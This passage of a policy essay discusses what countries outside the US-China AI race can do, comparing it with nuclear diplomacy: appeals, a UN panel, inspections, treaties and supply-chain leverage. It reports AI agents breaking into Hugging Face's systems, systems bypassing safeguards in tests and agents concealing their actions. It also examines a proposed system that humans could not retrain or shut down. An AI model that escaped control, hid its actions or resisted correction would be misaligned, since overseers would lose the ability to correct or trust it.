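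Others think the danger is small. The best available reviews found a low risk of catastrophe from the models they examined, and Anthropic's search found only four serious break-ins, all from tests built by the same outside partner. Early forecasts of nuclear winter were too severe, and early forecasts about AI may be too. This is a good reason not to treat disaster as likely today, but it is weaker as a forecast because the reviewers relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, which the countries in the race are trying to expand.

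The race may also be mainly commercial. Katzke and Futerman themselves wrote in 2024 that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, and that a race specifically for superintelligence had not yet shaped policy much. Delaney adds that private companies make many key decisions in the United States. In China, the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry and public services.

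If that is the better description, the security dilemma explains less of what is happening, and ordinary regulation could do more. Companies want customers and, unlike generals, have no reason to attack a rival's data centres. But commercial motives do not make the product any safer. An AI company that harms people owes them something even if it meant only to make money, as a chemical company does when it pollutes a river.

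Comparing AI with nuclear weapons could make matters worse. In a trust dilemma, a government races when it believes that its rival is racing, so describing an arms race as unstoppable can help to start one. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961, American intelligence had found only a handful of Soviet long-range missiles, but the United States went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles. Talk of a new Manhattan Project could likewise lead officials in Beijing to favour racing, particularly those who still doubt that superintelligence is possible.

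This is a serious objection to calling the competition an arms race, but a weaker one to comparing the position of bystanders, because they can describe what might happen to them without claiming that either side is about to win.

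## What can countries outside the AI race do, judging by the nuclear record?

Countries outside the AI race can probably get earlier warning of accidents, independent testing of new models and stricter rules on containing them, but they have much less chance of stopping the race. The nuclear powers accepted changes that required little sacrifice, such as the 1963 test ban, but refused to give up their weapons. Countries outside the race now have economic leverage that they lacked in the Cold War, but using it would be expensive and might force them to take sides.

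### Joint appeals

The closest successor to the non-aligned appeals of 1961 and 1984 is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched on 21 September 2026 (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories wrote that frontier AI poses "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed", and cited AI systems that had recently bypassed the safeguards in tests. According to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch, including those of Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the total at 21 countries and the European Commission.

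The signatories want mandatory safety tests, shared reports of incidents and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Tests and incident reports would cost the two leading countries far less than a halt, so by the nuclear record they are a sensible place to start. The institution has poorer prospects. The day after the launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would not accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*

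In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

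The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block or weaken the compact. They could also accept it and change nothing, as Khrushchev did in 1961 when he agreed entirely with Nehru. Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but calls warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.

The timetable is another weakness. The Manchester summit is set for November 2027, a year after Burnham's announcement (Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026). The United Nations' scientific panel on AI estimates that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, their capacity would be roughly three to eight times greater by the time the leaders met. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that today's safety methods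 have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Britain is also an unusual spokesman for bystanders because it is an American ally, hosts Google DeepMind's headquarters and voted against the UN's study of nuclear war in 2024. Burnham nonetheless presents it as an "honest broker" with ties to the United States, China and the European Union. Its position resembles that of Greece in the Six Nation Initiative. It can speak to the United States as an ally, but China has reason to doubt its neutrality.

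AI companies have joined one of these efforts, something makers of nuclear weapons never did. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, governments, researchers and leading AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The companies' involvement is useful because they run the tests and usually learn of an accident first. But a company can easily drop a pledge when a competitor pulls ahead.

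Leaders from Latin America, Asia and Africa played the main part in the nuclear appeals of the 1980s. Leaders from these regions have so far said more about access to AI than about catastrophe. President Lula of Brazil is an exception, telling the UN General Assembly that a handful of technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In the same debate, President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea warned mainly that AI could deepen inequality. Lula's complaint resembles the one made at Delhi in 1985, that a few people in distant cities decide for everyone, though he was talking about people who run companies.

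### Shared science

The UN now has a scientific panel on AI as well as one on nuclear war. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). An American diplomat said that governing AI "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (WTOP, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). China voted in favour and asked the panel to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries develop their own computing power, skills and institutions.

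The panel has worked fast. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The panel published a brief on the break-in on 21 September and summarised it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). By comparison, the UN's study of nuclear winter came out more than four years after the TTAPS paper.

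Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

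The brief gives countries outside the race an example of harm that has already happened, which they lacked for nuclear winter. Fallout in milk helped bring about the 1963 test ban, and a real break-in may be similarly persuasive. But small incidents may not come in time to prevent a large one. The panel itself had warned in July that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

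The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so it cannot study how the race might lead to war. It also works from existing research and therefore depends on what companies choose to publish. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a dispute over the panel's independence. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran and who sat on it, and richer countries strongly opposed this. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies.

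Governments discuss the panel's findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that the dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, but it can make different countries' rules compatible. Costa Rica suggested starting by 2027 with shared terms, comparable categories of risk and incident reports that any government can use. Countries could set up such a system without Washington's permission, and it would let a regulator in Nairobi learn quickly from an accident in Seoul.

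The dialogue's future is less secure than the panel's. Its mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). This should help other countries if it keeps an accident from turning into a war. But the channel is bilateral, so an AI system could escape control in a third country while only Washington and Beijing exchanged warnings. The leaders at Delhi had asked the superpowers to keep other countries informed, and countries outside the AI race could make the same request with little effort.

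### Checking by outsiders

In 1986 the Six Nation leaders offered to monitor a halt to nuclear tests at their own expense. Burnham has made a comparable offer for AI. The AI Security Institute would evaluate companies' models, share its expertise with other countries, and publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. President Macron of France also told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit AI models themselves. He added that France intends to take part in the race, so it would be auditing its competitors' models.

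AI is harder to monitor from a distance than an underground nuclear test. Satellites and grid records can reveal a large data centre's heat and power use, but not whether it is training a dangerous model or running a translation service. To find out, inspectors would have to go inside and examine the chips and the records of their use.

Countries outside the race could supply inspectors. Neither the United States nor China would let the other's engineers into its best laboratories, but each might tolerate inspectors from a country with no AI company to favour. British inspectors would probably struggle to get into Chinese laboratories. Inspectors from Singapore, Switzerland or Brazil might do better, but each country would first have to train enough specialists, and AI companies can pay those specialists far more.

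Inspectors also need a government willing to let them in. An American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to show new models to federal agencies up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the scheme is voluntary and explicitly rules out compulsory licences. The same government seems unlikely to force American companies to admit foreign inspectors.

A narrower agreement not to train or test frontier models on computers with live internet access might have better prospects. It would resemble the 1963 test ban, which stopped the tests that harmed outsiders and allowed the rest to continue underground. OpenAI already trains its frontier models without live internet access, so at least one leading company can work under such a rule. A misconfigured connection to the open internet caused the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed. Inspectors could check network connections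 without seeing how a model works. As with the test ban, the main defect would be that the race would continue out of sight. A sufficiently capable system might also find another way out.

### A treaty without the two leaders

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) shows that willing states can write a treaty without the powers they most want to restrain, but that it does not bind those powers. An AI treaty could have more effect because AI companies want to sell to its members, whereas warhead makers were not seeking customers in TPNW countries such as Ireland.

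Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign and research group, has proposed rules that could form the core of one. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he urged every country to license AI companies before they develop or release a system, and to hold them liable for harm. He also wants countries to halt the most dangerous work, particularly on AI that improves itself, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets.

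Aguirre addressed this to each country separately, but most could not do it alone. If Norway excluded an AI company, the company would lose a few million customers and Norwegians would lose the service. A treaty covering the whole European Union, Japan, Brazil and India would threaten a much larger share of the company's income, and no member would have to fear that the others would keep buying.

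The threat would still fail against a company that kept its best system for its own use, or lost control of a system during training. A treaty would therefore have to make access to members' markets depend on how a company trains its models, and would need inspectors to check. The United States might also respond with tariffs. The European Union has recently been moving the other way, and has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months.

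Countries have already agreed to set up one treaty organisation, but China leads it. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the chair of the Shanghai conference also called for stronger safeguards on frontier models. No Western country took part and few African ones did. Some participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments.

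### Leverage that bystanders lacked before

Outside countries supply much of what the race runs on. The judgements in the table are rough.

| What they could withhold | Who has it | How soon AI development would slow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Netherlands, Japan | A year or more | Chipmakers already own many machines |
| Advanced chips | Taiwan, South Korea | Months | Both rely on American protection |
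| Data-centre sites | Gulf and Nordic states, among others | Months or years | Companies can build elsewhere |
| Minerals | Chile, Kazakhstan, DR Congo | Months or years | China refines many of them |
| Customers | European Union, India, Japan | About a year, through lost income | Does not reach unreleased models |
| Researchers | Britain, Canada, India | Years | People are free to move |

The United States is already organising many of these suppliers. Pax Silica, the group it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the Netherlands, Chile and Kazakhstan. A supplier inside an American-led group may find it harder to use its leverage against American companies.

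The Netherlands perhaps has the most leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only established maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and are needed to make the most advanced AI chips. The Dutch government controls their export and, under American pressure, has never let one go to China.

Suppose the Dutch government refused to license any more of these machines until American AI companies accepted independent inspection. ASML's sales are roughly €30 billion a year, and about a third comes from these machines. Losing those sales would cost around €10 billion a year, a little under 1 percent of Dutch national income. If the European Union shared that cost, it would be about 0.06 percent of the Union's income. The actual loss would be somewhat smaller, because part of the money goes to foreign suppliers.

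Retaliation could do much more harm. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. The chips were cheap and simple, but carmakers in several countries soon ran short of them, and after about seven weeks the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control. The United States could do far more damage. ASML's San Diego plant makes the light source for its best machines, so Washington could stop their production. It could also impose tariffs, restrict access to American AI and cloud computing, or put pressure on a country that relies on the United States for defence.

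The embargo would also hit Taiwan and South Korea before the United States or China. Most of the machines go to chipmakers there, which supply American companies. Machines already in use would keep running, so the supply of AI chips would hardly change for a year or more. ASML could reduce the supply sooner by withdrawing its engineers and spare parts, but this would also disrupt the supply of chips for phones and hospital equipment.

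The Dutch also could not press both rivals equally. They have already denied China the machines, so a new embargo would hurt only the American side and narrow its lead. Officials in Washington would see that as helping Beijing, and some Dutch voters might agree. The American reaction to New Zealand's port ban suggests that even a modest request could draw a harsh response if other suppliers might make the same request.

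A coalition could reduce these problems by sharing the losses and making both rivals meet the same conditions. The Dutch could also ask for something smaller, such as a rule that chipmakers help track where advanced chips go. Inspectors would need that information anyway. But the Dutch government has kept to diplomacy, joining Pax Silica in June 2026 and signing the Finnish and Norwegian appeal in September.

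### A plan to bargain with Washington

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has published a bolder plan for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the countries of Europe. The author expects American companies to develop superintelligence and suggests that the United States might then produce 99 percent of the world's output. The plan is meant to keep other countries from ending up at America's mercy.

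The United States needs these middle powers' help to stay ahead of China, so they should first offer it in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. They could host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and become large customers. If the United States still refused them access, they should be ready to sell their chips and machinery to China instead. Later they might even demand "kill switches", an agreed ability to destroy American data centres if the United States cut them off.

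If the United States nevertheless seemed about to dominate the world, the middle powers would demand a pause or slowdown. The author thinks that Washington might refuse and that a pause would only delay superintelligence, so the middle powers should also demand that the finished system refuse to help anyone attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Americans could still become as rich as they liked.

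This resembles the promise that the non-aligned summit wanted in 1983, that nuclear powers would never attack countries without nuclear weapons. A system that refused to cooperate would enforce such a promise even if a government wanted to break it. But the Forethought paper points out that for the promise to be binding, Americans would have to be unable to retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one, which would mean handing power to AI permanently. Checking the arrangement would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than inspecting a machine.

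That is a very serious drawback, because it would mean deliberately giving up control of the system. If its designers had misunderstood what respecting sovereignty involves, nobody could correct the mistake. A country that feared foreign domination above all might accept this, but one that mainly feared an accident would be asking for the kind of system it feared.

The early steps have drawbacks for other bystanders too. Helping the United States win speeds up the race, and turning to China would speed up China's side of it. The author also suggests that middle powers keep nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, as a bargaining tool, which would leave Indonesia exposed to one danger to protect Britain from another. The author concedes that a world with several strong powers may be more prone to war and reckless competition, and that alerting governments to superintelligence might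 bring it sooner.

Some of the plan's smaller demands would be worth making on their own. Countries could ask to see the rules that developers write for AI systems used by the US government, and insist that military AI comply with international law.

### Can a country stay neutral?

A government that stayed out of both nuclear alliances in 1961 gave up protection but little else, since it had no use for missiles. Staying out of the AI race is harder because nearly every country wants AI. The AI Frontiers essay *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that whether countries can stay neutral depends on what Washington and Beijing think they are racing for.

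If the United States and China see AI mainly as a weapon, they will keep their best models for trusted partners. Other countries will then have to choose a patron, make themselves indispensable and prove that they can guard secrets, much as NATO allies do. If the two rivals see AI more as a commodity like oil, they will sell it widely, and a country such as India can deal with both. Outsiders will be in the hardest position if the United States restricts its models while China offers slightly older ones cheaply. A country that chose the cheaper offer might later need the better models for its own defence.

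So far, countries can deal with both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and a few weeks later its president attended the opening of China's AI conference, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Costa Rica also joined Pax Silica, after it and Spain led the UN talks that created the scientific panel. Companies in several countries use both American and Chinese models. But countries have given up little by making these choices, because the Pax Silica declaration is not binding and the commitments of China's organisation are unclear. Staying neutral would be harder if Washington made its models available only to countries that gave up Chinese ones. Many members of Pax Silica are already asking for reassurance about access, after the American government held up the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5.

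Neutrality would protect a country only from being drawn into the dispute. Staying out of both blocs would not have kept nuclear smoke away from Tanzania, and it would not keep out an AI system that had escaped its developer. A neutral government therefore still has reason to press both sides on safety, and its neutrality may make it more believable.

### Do these governments want restraint?

Many governments outside the race want access to AI sooner. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN collected before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, also stressed finance and help with using AI for development. Even the November declaration on AI safety, which Canada's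 prime minister published as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), promises AI that is "widely available to all".

Countries outside the race have good reason to care about access to AI. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for everyone else. A health minister who is short of doctors may reasonably worry more about missing out on current AI than about losing control of future systems.

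Outsiders who buy frontier models help to pay for the next ones, and those who host data centres help to train them, whereas nobody in Indonesia paid for American warheads. This weakens the complaint that the leading countries in AI are forcing a risk on unwilling bystanders.

But a country can want useful AI without accepting the risk of superintelligence. Indonesia kept its right to civil nuclear energy under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nobody took this as consent to the arms race. The UN's consultations were largely held before the Hugging Face break-in, so some governments might answer differently now. The groups that put safety first were organisations that chose to write in, so they may not speak for the public.

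China and the United States are competing for partners, so a government that wants access to their AI could bargain for safety. It could agree to buy from either country only if the seller allows outside testing and promises prompt warning of accidents. It would do better to ask for both before signing a contract than to follow the timing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
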